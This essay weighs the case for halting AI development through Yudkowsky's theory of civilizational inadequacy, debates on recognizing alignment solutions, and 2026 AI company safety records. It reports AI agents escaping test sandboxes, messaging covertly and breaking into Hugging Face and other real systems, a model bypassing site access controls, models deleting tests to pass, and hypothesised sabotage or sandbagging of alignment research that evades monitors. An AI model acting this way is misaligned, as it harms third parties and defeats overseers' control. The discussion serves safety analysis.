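Yudkowsky warned that a person could expect to improve substantially on civilization's knowledge only zero to two times in a lifetime, with years of effort each time. It is far easier to pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, which he compared to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, as opposed to winning it oneself. Solving alignment is like running the race, but deciding whether to support a halt is more like picking a runner, since experts already disagree about it in public.

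To get from the theory to a halt, an advocate has to add several premises:

- Alignment research is one of the things that civilization does badly. The theory describes how a field can fail, but only evidence about this field can show that it is failing.
- No small group can get around the failure, as MIRI once hoped to.
- Alignment has to work on the first critical try, whereas the Bank of Japan and American hospitals could change course after years of harm.
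- The same civilization can manage to stop, and stopping would leave it better placed. This is not obvious, partly because a more competent civilization might also build dangerous AI sooner.

MIRI's opinion of the second premise changed a great deal between 2017 and 2023, after its research programme had "largely failed". Its opinion of academia and government had been low all along. Its move from research to calling for a halt therefore seems to have come more from losing confidence in a way around civilization's failures than from learning anything new about civilization.

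The last premise is hard to reconcile with the book. Yudkowsky wrote that grossly inadequate systems tend to be "unfixable by individual non-billionaires", and he counted politics among the worst of them. In his account, voters avoid candidates they expect other voters to reject. Journalists treat unusual proposals as blunders, which makes them blunders, so politicians keep quiet about them. An international halt would have been such a proposal in 2017.

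But an arrangement that rests on what people expect of each other can collapse quickly when those expectations change. Yudkowsky thinks this happened with gay marriage in the United States, where opinion shifted slowly for years and then politicians changed their positions almost at once. He says something similar happened with AI in 2014, when an offhand remark by Elon Musk about "summoning the demon" made the dangers of advanced AI a respectable topic after a careful essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking had failed to. Three years later, Yudkowsky was still hearing from AI researchers who were afraid to voice their worries. If that silence was an equilibrium of this kind, persuading people to speak openly was a sensible way to attack it, and MIRI's later turn to public communication fits the theory better than its pessimism about politics might suggest.

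### Objections to the theory

Yudkowsky chose his cases because they were failures, and he himself calls the Bank of Japan example "cherry-picked". We therefore cannot use them to estimate how often civilization fails. Some of the book's own examples could equally be counted as successes. Infections from tubes in patients' veins once killed 60,000 Americans a year, and a five-item checklist could at least halve the number of infections. Hospitals were slow to adopt such precautions, but when some did, infections fell by 43% nationwide. Anaesthetists cut deaths by a factor of about a hundred after they adopted simple monitoring standards.

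The theory can accommodate these successes. Anaesthetists had good reason to improve because they faced lawsuits when patients died, and it was usually easy to tell who was responsible. Yudkowsky also says that finding one thing to mock is a bad way to establish inadequacy, and that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate. These are sensible cautions, but they leave the theory without a failure rate. Researchers can use it to decide where to look for trouble in AI research, but they still have to check whether the trouble is there.

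A reader commenting on *Living in an Inadequate World* proposed a way to estimate the rate. Historians often judge a decision with much the same information as the people who made it but different incentives, so one could count how often the two groups disagree. In military history, which the reader knew best, careful scholarship often overturns popular claims that somebody blundered. For example, the German air force switched to night bombing in 1940 because its losses forced it to. Other claims hold up, such as that Germany blundered by not building enough of a good night fighter. If this impression is right, outsiders see more inadequacy than there is, though some of what they see is real.

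Yudkowsky has made this kind of error, misjudging what a science could do because it seemed to be in bad shape generally. After experiments had ruled out 90% of the range where the Higgs boson might be, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the particle, which their theories predicted. Attacks on string theory had given him the impression that modern theoretical physics was unsound. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining 10%, and he raised his opinion of the field.

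Reviewers were most critical of the later chapters, where Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modesty, the habit of deferring to experts or majority opinion because you might be deluding yourself. In *Why Be Contrarian?* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson read the book as a defence of Yudkowsky's contrarian stance. Alexander, in the Slate Star Codex review, called this part the biggest disappointment because he thought Yudkowsky had never seriously addressed how useful it often is to take the outside view, which means judging your own case by how things usually turn out for people in your position. Alexander's father, for example, repeatedly came home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, and each time his family reminded him that buyers always regretted it.

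Yudkowsky says in his defence that he has not seen modest people achieve more than others. Alexander answers that modesty is meant to prevent disasters, so its successes are disasters that didn't happen. He compares the book's advice to a guide that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks but is sent only to Warren Buffett. Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is milder. It does not accept that modesty is harmful in general, but it concludes that Yudkowsky's book helps to identify areas where it is.

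Alexander's point gives advocates of a halt some support. If modesty is meant to avoid disasters, a modest AI company would doubt its own judgment that its systems are safe, and would wait. But modesty is also a reason for the advocates to doubt themselves, since they are very confident of a conclusion that many experts reject.

Another of Aaronson's readers complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as the only disinterested ones, and that such a person is worth hearing if they have been right a few times. The complaint is still fair when applied to MIRI. Donors fund it, and they may find it hard to judge technical research and may give more when they are frightened. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, outsiders should take that into account. They should also consider that MIRI publicly called its main research programme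 a failure, which it would have had little reason to tell donors if its aim were to raise money.

Yudkowsky's remedy for overconfidence is to run experiments, bet real money and admit mistakes. That works for questions about light bulbs and particles, but it cannot settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to collect on the bet. People on both sides can still bet on smaller questions, such as how fast AI will improve. By 2017 Yudkowsky had lost one such bet to the friend who had questioned him about Japan, because AI had improved faster than he expected.

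## Whether science could recognize a solution to alignment

*Inadequate Equilibria* counts slow progress on alignment as inadequacy only if researchers are neglecting work that could lead to a solution. Yudkowsky and Soares believe researchers are neglecting such work. They both think alignment is solvable but doubt that today's institutions could tell a real solution from a false one.

### A textbook from the future

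In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He began by saying that none of them made alignment impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice.

He illustrated this with a change in how engineers build neural networks. A network passes signals through many layers of simple units, and training corrects the early layers by sending an error signal back through the later ones. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. Each layer multiplies the error signal by the slope of its function, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink the signal to (1/4)^10, about a millionth, ignoring the other numbers involved. The ReLU, which largely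 replaced the sigmoid, outputs the larger of *x* and 0. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal for those inputs. The ReLU is both simpler and better, but the field took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to attempt the first superintelligence with methods like the sigmoid, before the field has adopted simpler ones that work better.

Engineers could tell that ReLUs were better by seeing that deep networks trained better with them. Someone who found the equivalent idea for aligning a superintelligence would either have no superintelligence to test it on or be testing it for the first time on one that could kill them.

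Soares also thinks the problem is manageable. In 2022 he called it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", perhaps somewhat harder or easier than physics. Many people assumed he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult technically, which he listed among his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He was less hopeful than this suggests because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

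The difficulty he stresses most is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough among apes. Humans became clever enough to understand the end but did not adopt it as their own, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving. Critics of the analogy reply that evolution could adjust only genes, which shape a brain indirectly, whereas training adjusts the network itself. That gives developers more control than evolution had, though they still have to know what to reward.

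Yudkowsky is pessimistic because researchers have limited time, as more and more groups will become able to build dangerous AI, and because their method has to work on the first critical try. He thought either condition alone would make the challenge a threat to humanity by historical standards. So even in his account, some of the danger comes from the task itself, and a well-run civilization would face it too.

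### Soares's three obstacles

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) recalls that AI researchers once tried to work out how minds function. They failed, and engineers have since got better results by training enormous networks without understanding them. Soares thinks the prospects for alignment are dim without a science of artificial minds, and he sees three obstacles to relying on such a science.

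One problem is that insights into alignment would also make AI more capable. To direct a system, researchers have to understand how it works, and Soares expects them to find a tangle of hacks and coincidences. Anyone who understands it well enough to change the system's goals can also see where it is inefficient or makes errors. He thinks such faults are easier to spot and fix, so capability would improve first and alignment would always lag behind. There is some precedent for this in training models on human feedback, a technique that alignment researchers helped develop and that made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell.

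A reader of the essay objected that these are different kinds of understanding. Predicting how a network will behave in new situations might take only a theory of its large-scale properties, while rebuilding it as an efficient machine would take detailed knowledge of its parts. Another reader thought Soares had the order wrong, arguing that the Wright brothers worked out how to steer an aircraft only after long effort building gliders that flew well, so a rule of "control first" would have held them back. This is a good argument for learning by building, but only when the builders can survive their failures.

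The next obstacle Soares describes is that officials could not tell real solutions from false ones. He imagines that the world has halted AI and must decide who may start again. The decision would be hard but possible if several teams had shown they understood existing systems, for instance by hand-writing programs that do what trained networks do, or by predicting odd failures before anyone observed them. Officials could then follow the scientists' consensus.

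He expects something more like a trade fair. One company would point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another would present tests showing that its AI can't yet deceive people, and another would promise to have AIs solve alignment. Perhaps none of them would be close to a solution, but no applicant would say so. An official who couldn't explain what was missing would also find it hard to keep refusing companies with money and status.

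One reader answered that regulators can also err by forbidding nearly everything, as American ethics boards do with medical experiments. The American rules on fish-oil feed for babies are a similar case. Officials who cannot recognize a solution might therefore refuse a real one for decades. That would be harmful, but advocates of a halt would much prefer it to approving a false one. Which mistake officials would make depends on who pressures them, and the parents of those babies had far less influence than AI companies have.

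Even a good theory of alignment might fail the first time it mattered. Soares compares this to letting a man called Bob play dictator in his home town, then making him dictator of a country. Bob may behave well while his neighbours can still beat him up or take the job away, but they learn little from this about what he would do with an army. A laboratory can only imitate the situation of an AI that really could seize power, and researchers would have to rely on the theory they were testing to know whether the imitation was close enough. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests, with only small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would still give an engineer the wrong results for cargo sent at close to the speed of light.

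The usual reply is to move in small steps. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* goes through Yudkowsky's 2022 list point by point (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). It grants that methods that worked on GPT-3 may not work on GPT-5.4, but argues that they don't have to, because developers need only get safely from each model to the next. A commenter replied that this relies on an increasingly intelligent opponent doing nothing drastic before its makers have updated their defences. Small steps do reduce how much changes at the first critical try, but they help only if developers notice when a step has gone wrong.

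### Telling progress from noise

In point 38 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky made a broader version of the complaint about officials. He wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and had no "recognition function", or ability to tell real progress from work that only looks like it. He thought most researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and he predicted that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

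This is the theory of *Inadequate Equilibria* applied to one field, with funders who cannot judge the papers that researchers need to publish.

Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing that he no longer expected "this civilization as it stands" to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that people would need to become more intelligent first. His reason was that our civilization and its "academic bureaucracy" cannot tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus".

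A calculation with invented numbers shows why more time might not help. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed solutions would work, and that reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 90% of the false ones, an approved proposal has a 1% chance of working. If they approve only 10% of the false ones, the chance rises to about 8%. To raise it to 90%, they could approve only about one in every thousand false proposals. Another thirty years of proposals would not change these odds unless the proposals or the reviewers improved, though smarter humans might improve both.

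But if nobody can tell real progress from noise, it is unclear how Yudkowsky knows that the field has made none. He implies in his list that he is an exception, writing that funders can't judge the work without him standing over their shoulders. Outsiders have no obvious way to check his judgement either. MIRI's history does give him some support, since its researchers were able to conclude without a superintelligence that their own programme had largely failed. It seems easier to see that an approach is stuck than to confirm that one works.

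### How sure anyone can be

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, doubts that anyone can know this far ahead how difficult alignment is. In 2011 he was already arguing that people should enhance human minds before attempting alignment. At the time, he thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve the problem quickly. After MIRI began calling for a halt, he suspected it had become overconfident about how difficult the problem was.

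Dai still thinks the risk justifies something like a pause. He put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if alignment succeeds at about the same. By catastrophe he means losing most of the future's potential value, which includes more than extinction. The total chance is then about 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who accepts these numbers can support a halt without claiming to know that fifty years would be too short.

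He also pointed out a difficulty in using the 2023 statement to persuade governments. If civilization can't tell good alignment work from bad, policymakers can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about it. MIRI's staff answered that policymakers can more easily check that the problem is unsolved, that researchers disagree on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time. This answer is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI could plausibly take over but argues that Yudkowsky's confidence, which it puts at more than 98%, is unjustified. It also raises the worry that such confidence has made the whole issue less credible.

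New concepts can also arrive suddenly. A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update gave the example of special relativity. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, because they assumed that something must be at absolute rest. Einstein dropped that assumption in 1905. The reader thought alignment might be solved within ten years if more people approached it from different starting points.

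The example is a good reason not to assume that slow progress will stay slow. But the reader added that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas, never made the final leap even after Einstein had published. Leading experts can fail to accept a solution they have already been shown. Physics recovered because other physicists could test the theory's predictions and had plenty of time to do so.

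Soares admits that his view has a related weakness. He expects AI systems to do well on many alignment tests before their abilities leap ahead, so good results now are little evidence against his view. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a leap, but he expected to recognize those levels only when he saw them. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that no sharp jump has happened yet, although AI companies use AI heavily in their own research. This should count somewhat against Soares's view, but it's hard to say how much because he named no threshold in advance.

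The same disagreement affects how people read particular results. Developers often score a programming model by whether its code passes a set of tests. Earlier models sometimes "passed" by deleting the tests, and newer ones do so less often. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* took this as evidence that developers know how to make a model pursue the real result. Another cited current models' tendency to seek apparent success as evidence of the opposite. Deletions would become less frequent whether the models had come to care about working code or had learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that people catch, so counting them can't show which happened.

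Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks current models are quite well aligned but that alignment will probably become much harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he uses a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an open question in computer science) to impossible. If people can detect and evaluate every fault, Hubinger expects alignment to be about as hard as the steam engine and developers to cope. He argues that researchers have seen little evidence to rule out a problem as hard as Apollo.

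*How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that alignment work is 10% to 20% done and not on track to finish in time. A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion, thinks that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution. Both describe their figures as rough. A field that was good at recognizing a solution could better measure how much work remained.

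### Mathematics has a checker

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when people can check the results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

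Whether AI's success in mathematics suggests it could also solve alignment depends largely on how mathematicians deal with failed attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. More than 90% of the problems therefore yielded nothing worth publishing, which did no harm because mathematicians can discard a bad proof before anyone relies on it. Within four days of the release, three of the published proofs had also been discarded, and 14 others had needed repairs.

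OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, for 42% of the results (about 156). A small, well-studied program accepts or rejects each proof by the same rules, whether a professor or an untrustworthy machine wrote it. The share of false proofs that get through, a term in the earlier calculation, is therefore close to zero. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate ordinary mathematical writing into checkable form, was changing the field.

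Lean confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results. This check is usually manageable in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on what the problem is. For alignment, nobody has a formal statement that captures what people want from a superintelligence.

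A reader of Soares's 2023 essay proposed keeping a powerful AI in a sealed environment and letting out only outputs that a computer had verified. These might eventually include designs for AI systems, with proofs that the systems were aligned. The reader acknowledged that this would require a formal definition of alignment, which does not exist.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argues that many alignment problems are either ill-defined or too hard, partly because computer programs are so varied that mathematicians can prove little about them in general. Some theories of decision-making, for example, need an account of what would follow if a logical truth were false. No such situation exists, so philosophers would first have to decide what properties the account should have. A machine can check a proof based on those properties, but not whether philosophers chose the right ones.

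In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the new results in mathematics to have practical uses once human mathematicians understand the ideas in them, and he gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central. Human understanding matters even more for alignment. People could be certain a theorem about an AI was true without understanding the proof, but they would still have to understand the AI well enough to know whether the theorem made it safe.

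Alignment has some weaker checks. One is to work out the method a network has learned, write it out by hand, and see whether the handwritten version behaves like the network. The researcher Neel Nanda worked out how a small network does modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Soares thinks this is the right sort of understanding, but that researchers are very far from having it for large models.

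Researchers can also test a detection method by deliberately training a model to behave badly in certain circumstances and checking whether the method finds the fault. Because they planted the fault, they can measure how often the method is wrong. Simple detectors based on a model's internal activity have done very well on such planted deception, but faults that arise on their own may look different inside the network. Hubinger adds that finding a fault does not fix it, and that training a model to satisfy a detector may only teach it to escape detection.

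A third approach tests whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one experiment, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with help from a language model that had the whole text. In one conversation, the participant asked for the passage behind the model's answer and noticed that it supported a different answer. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which some researchers take as evidence that supervision can keep up with more capable systems. Others who did follow-up work think the pairs did well because people and models were good at different things. People at the time read more carefully than models did, an advantage that would disappear with a model that was better at everything.

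These checks show that Yudkowsky overstated the problem if he meant that the field can't recognize good work at all. Researchers can recognize good work on small networks and on faults they planted themselves. They can't yet confirm that a method would work on a system more capable than they are, which is the case that matters for a halt.

### Handing the work to AI

AI companies hope to use AI to do much of the alignment research. If today's model is trustworthy, it can help align a slightly stronger one, which can help with the next. Hubinger calls this the main hope, and his main worry about it is sabotage. A misaligned model would not have to seize power itself if it could align its successor to its own aims. It might be able to spoil the research just by reversing the sign of some results, which would take little reasoning and leave little for a monitor to notice.

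Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read it for signs of sabotage. Hubinger expects this to help mainly when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down its steps. One reader replied that a model that had to keep its sabotage out of its written reasoning could do far less damage. Another pointed out that supervisors can cross-check the work and set traps, so a model attempting sabotage would have to reason hard about how to avoid getting caught, and that reasoning might appear in what it writes.

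People also disagree about whether each step will be harder than the last. Hubinger thinks the gap in ability between one model and its successor keeps widening, partly because the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially. A critic answered that the gap looks roughly constant on other measures, such as scores from head-to-head model comparisons, though they expect progress to speed up eventually. If the gap stays constant, a method that worked for one step is more likely to work for the next, but people would still need a way to confirm that it had worked.

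Supervisors can catch a model holding back most easily on tasks where they know the right answer, which they don't in research on an open question. If a model reported after a month that a promising approach had failed, its supervisors might be unable to tell whether the approach was bad or the model had stopped trying. They could repeat the work with another model, but models trained in similar ways may share the same fault. A false report of failure could also make alignment look harder than it is, so both supporters and opponents of a halt have reason to want reliable reports.

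AI can help with alignment even where checks are weak. Supervisors can accept a verified proof or tested code from a model they don't trust, though they still have to decide whether it bears on the real problem. Some mathematicians are already trying to turn more of alignment into work that can be checked this way. One of them described a public collection of open problems generated by Claude and GPT, which runs to more than a hundred pages and is arranged in eight research agendas. If AI solves many of these and researchers can show that stronger systems have become safer as a result, the case for premise 3 of the competence reading will be weaker. It will be good evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint if the problems are solved but nobody can say whether alignment is any closer.

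## Whether AI companies can be careful enough

A reliable way to check alignment work would help only if the companies building frontier AI used it and stopped when the results were bad. Premise 3 of the competence reading covers companies as well as science, and a company can fail even when its researchers know what to do.

Yudkowsky wrote a standard for AI companies long before he called for a halt. He used to complain that there was "no good guy group in AGI", and a researcher asked him what a good project would need. He wrote his answer in November 2017, the month *Inadequate Equilibria* came out, and MIRI published it in 2022.

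### Six dimensions

Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* describes several levels of effort on each dimension, starting with token effort. Projects at the "improving" level do better, but he still considers them inadequate.

| Dimension | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose the whole idea of alignment do not control the project | Every board member understands the danger, and the board lets technical staff keep the means to erase the AI |
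| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at some cost to their standing | Everyone agrees on secrecy, and people learn only what their own work requires |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders say vague things about sharing the benefits | Leaders commit to what humanity would want on reflection, and put not destroying it first |
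| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AIs do not automatically obey | The technical lead can invent deep new safeguards and has almost unlimited authority to impose them |
| Resources | The project has enough money and talent to attract more | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

The emphasis on secrecy comes from Yudkowsky's forecast that the first project with AGI would need at least a year before it could align the system well enough for even one narrow job, stopping anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, he expected, anyone with a copy could strip out the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world, so a leak would be fatal, as would a careless rival close behind. Someone who expects several companies to advance side by side, with no single decisive system, has less reason to demand a two-year lead.

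Strength on one dimension does not make up for weakness on another. Merging with a more secretive project does not improve a project's security either. Yudkowsky rates the combined project at the lower of the two levels, because secrets can leak from the less secure half.

He also described a level he called unrealistic, a single global project with vastly more computing power than anyone else and ten or more extra years to get alignment right. He imagined people in alternative histories doing it this way, after turning centuries earlier towards "more competent civilizational equilibria". This is about as direct a statement of the competence reading as he has made, since those people are also human and differ from us mainly in how they organise themselves.

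Yudkowsky considers alignment mindset the hardest dimension, and outsiders can hardly check it. People who lack it can't tell who has it, so a company can't simply hire someone who does. In 2017 he thought a new project could get it essentially only by trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out one led by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. A regulator can make little use of a standard that only two or three people can apply. Under such a standard, Yudkowsky would also be judging companies partly by how far they agree with him. Most of the other dimensions are easier to check. For example, anyone with access to a company's rules can find out whether its executives can overrule its safety staff.

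At the time, he thought DeepMind might have a chance if it created a closed and secure group with the right mindset, and that OpenAI was further behind. If he had been given a lot of money, he would have started by moving the most trustworthy OpenAI researchers into a new organisation. A group of OpenAI researchers did leave in 2021 to found Anthropic, though not on his terms, so Anthropic's record is a partial test of how much difference starting a new organisation makes.

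### The logistic success curve

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in the same month, explains why he doesn't think a company halfway to this standard would be about half as dangerous. In the dialogue, Coral is a computer security expert, and Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that someone could trick the drones into handing out money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to give it to just anyone.

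Mr. Topaz lacks even what Coral calls ordinary paranoia, the habit of guarding against attacks one can think of. Security mindset, which is rarer, means looking for the assumptions on which a whole design depends and changing the design so that fewer of them have to be true. As evidence that it is rare, Coral cites websites that require capital letters and digits in every password. Users type "Password1!", which is easier to guess than a few random words. The rule impresses customers and investors, who don't see the flaw either.

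Amber hopes that tactful advice could raise the chance of secure drones from zero to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against Mr. Topaz are a million to one, advice that makes him five times as likely to succeed still leaves the odds against him at 200,000 to one.

The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, behaves like this. Let *c* be a project's competence, *d* the difficulty of its task and *P* its chance of success:

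P = 1/(1 + e^-(c - d))

Yudkowsky names the curve but gives only odds, so the equation is a rendering of his idea, and the symbols are not his. The odds of success are *P*/(1 − *P*), which works out to e^(c − d). Adding about 2.3 to *c* therefore multiplies the odds by ten, wherever the project starts. (Only the gap between *c* and *d* matters, so a low chance of success does not by itself show which of them is to blame.) The effect on the chance of success varies enormously:

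| Odds of success before | Odds after | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1,000,000 | 1:200,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1:10,000 | 1:1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1:1 | 10:1 | 50% | 91% | 41 |
| 10:1 | 100:1 | 91% | 99% | 8 |

Coral would gladly help a project that already had a 15% chance of success. The fivefold improvement in the odds that doesn't help Mr. Topaz would raise such a project's chance to 47%.

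We can't tell from the curve where AI companies are on it. If they are near the bottom, a better monitoring system or a larger safety team would do almost no good, and it makes sense to stop them instead. If they are near the middle, such improvements are among the most useful things anyone can do.

Someone who is unsure of the companies' odds of success could reasonably work to make them more careful and also want them to stop. Suppose this person thinks the odds are equally likely to be 1:10,000 or 1:1. Improving the odds tenfold would raise the overall chance of success from about 25% to about 45%. Nearly all of that large gain comes from the case where the odds were already 1:1, and failure would still be more likely than success.

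### The companies' record in 2026

The leading AI companies are more careful than Mr. Topaz. They employ people to work on alignment, test their models for dangerous abilities, and publish much of what they find. On Yudkowsky's scale they have gone beyond the token level on most dimensions, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how far.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company missed the warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One internal team noticed both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the people who dealt with the outage did not realise what the agents had been using the service for. They closed a known hole, rebuilt the service and restarted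 the tests. By July 8 the agents had found another way to do the same things. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, about a week after the break-in.

Closing the known vulnerability was ordinary paranoia, whereas a security mindset would have meant asking whether the tests were safe to run at all, since the agents had already disproved an assumption the tests depended on.

OpenAI also did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests, though it was already doing so in much of its other work. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence for premise 3 than an unsolved scientific problem would be, because OpenAI already knew how to do this monitoring.

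Other failures took even longer to come to light. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents of agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, while repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. When a grader accepts an answer that a model got by cheating, training makes the model more likely to cheat again.

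Anthropic's failures look more like carelessness by the company than a model trying to get past its restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left one of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's model, then broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the original search had missed. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

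Not all of Anthropic's incidents can be blamed on a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

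In 2017 Yudkowsky worried mostly about people getting in and taking the code. That danger is real. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. Catching a spy counts in OpenAI's favour, but a company can't know how many it has missed. In 2026, however, the known break-ins came from AI systems getting out. Companies have become much more secretive since 2017 and now keep their strongest models to themselves, which is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. Secrecy did not protect Hugging Face, because the model chiefly responsible for the break-in there was one that OpenAI never meant to release.

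*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these fears are. Still, some people with direct knowledge of the models have reached much the same conclusion as outside advocates of a halt.

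Nobody seems to have the two-year lead that Yudkowsky required. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its own soon. A company that slows down to be careful must therefore expect others to catch up. The number of competitors also matters. If five companies each had an independent 91% chance of success, and any one failure would be fatal, the chance that all five succeeded would be about 62%.

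### Ratings and broken pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contains the most recent independent ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta received a D+, two Chinese companies each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Anthropic's lead suggests that a company founded by people worried about safety behaves better, but not by much. The overall grades are averages, and under Yudkowsky's standard the weakest area would count most. Every company scored lowest, or tied for lowest, in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

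Advocates of a halt should not rely too heavily on these grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the companies. But the reviewers also gave credit for published policies and frameworks, some of which may do little to improve safety, and they stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the worst incident of the year.

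The reviewers especially criticized changes to the companies' pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped published promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, in some cases making the promises depend on what competitors do. The reviewers want Anthropic to reverse this change, made in the third version of its safety policy, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

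Over the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the companies would pause only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has promised to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

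AI companies face the prisoner's dilemma described in *Inadequate Equilibria*. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and may barely reduce the danger, so its leaders can sincerely want everyone to stop and still keep going. Weaker pledges are therefore good evidence that executives can't be relied on to stop when stopping would hurt their companies, though they do little to show that the executives are stupid or wicked.

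OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is evidence in the other direction. Without needing rivals to agree first, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it was preparing for release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A company will evidently stop for a while after a serious and embarrassing failure, which is useful if people survive the failure.

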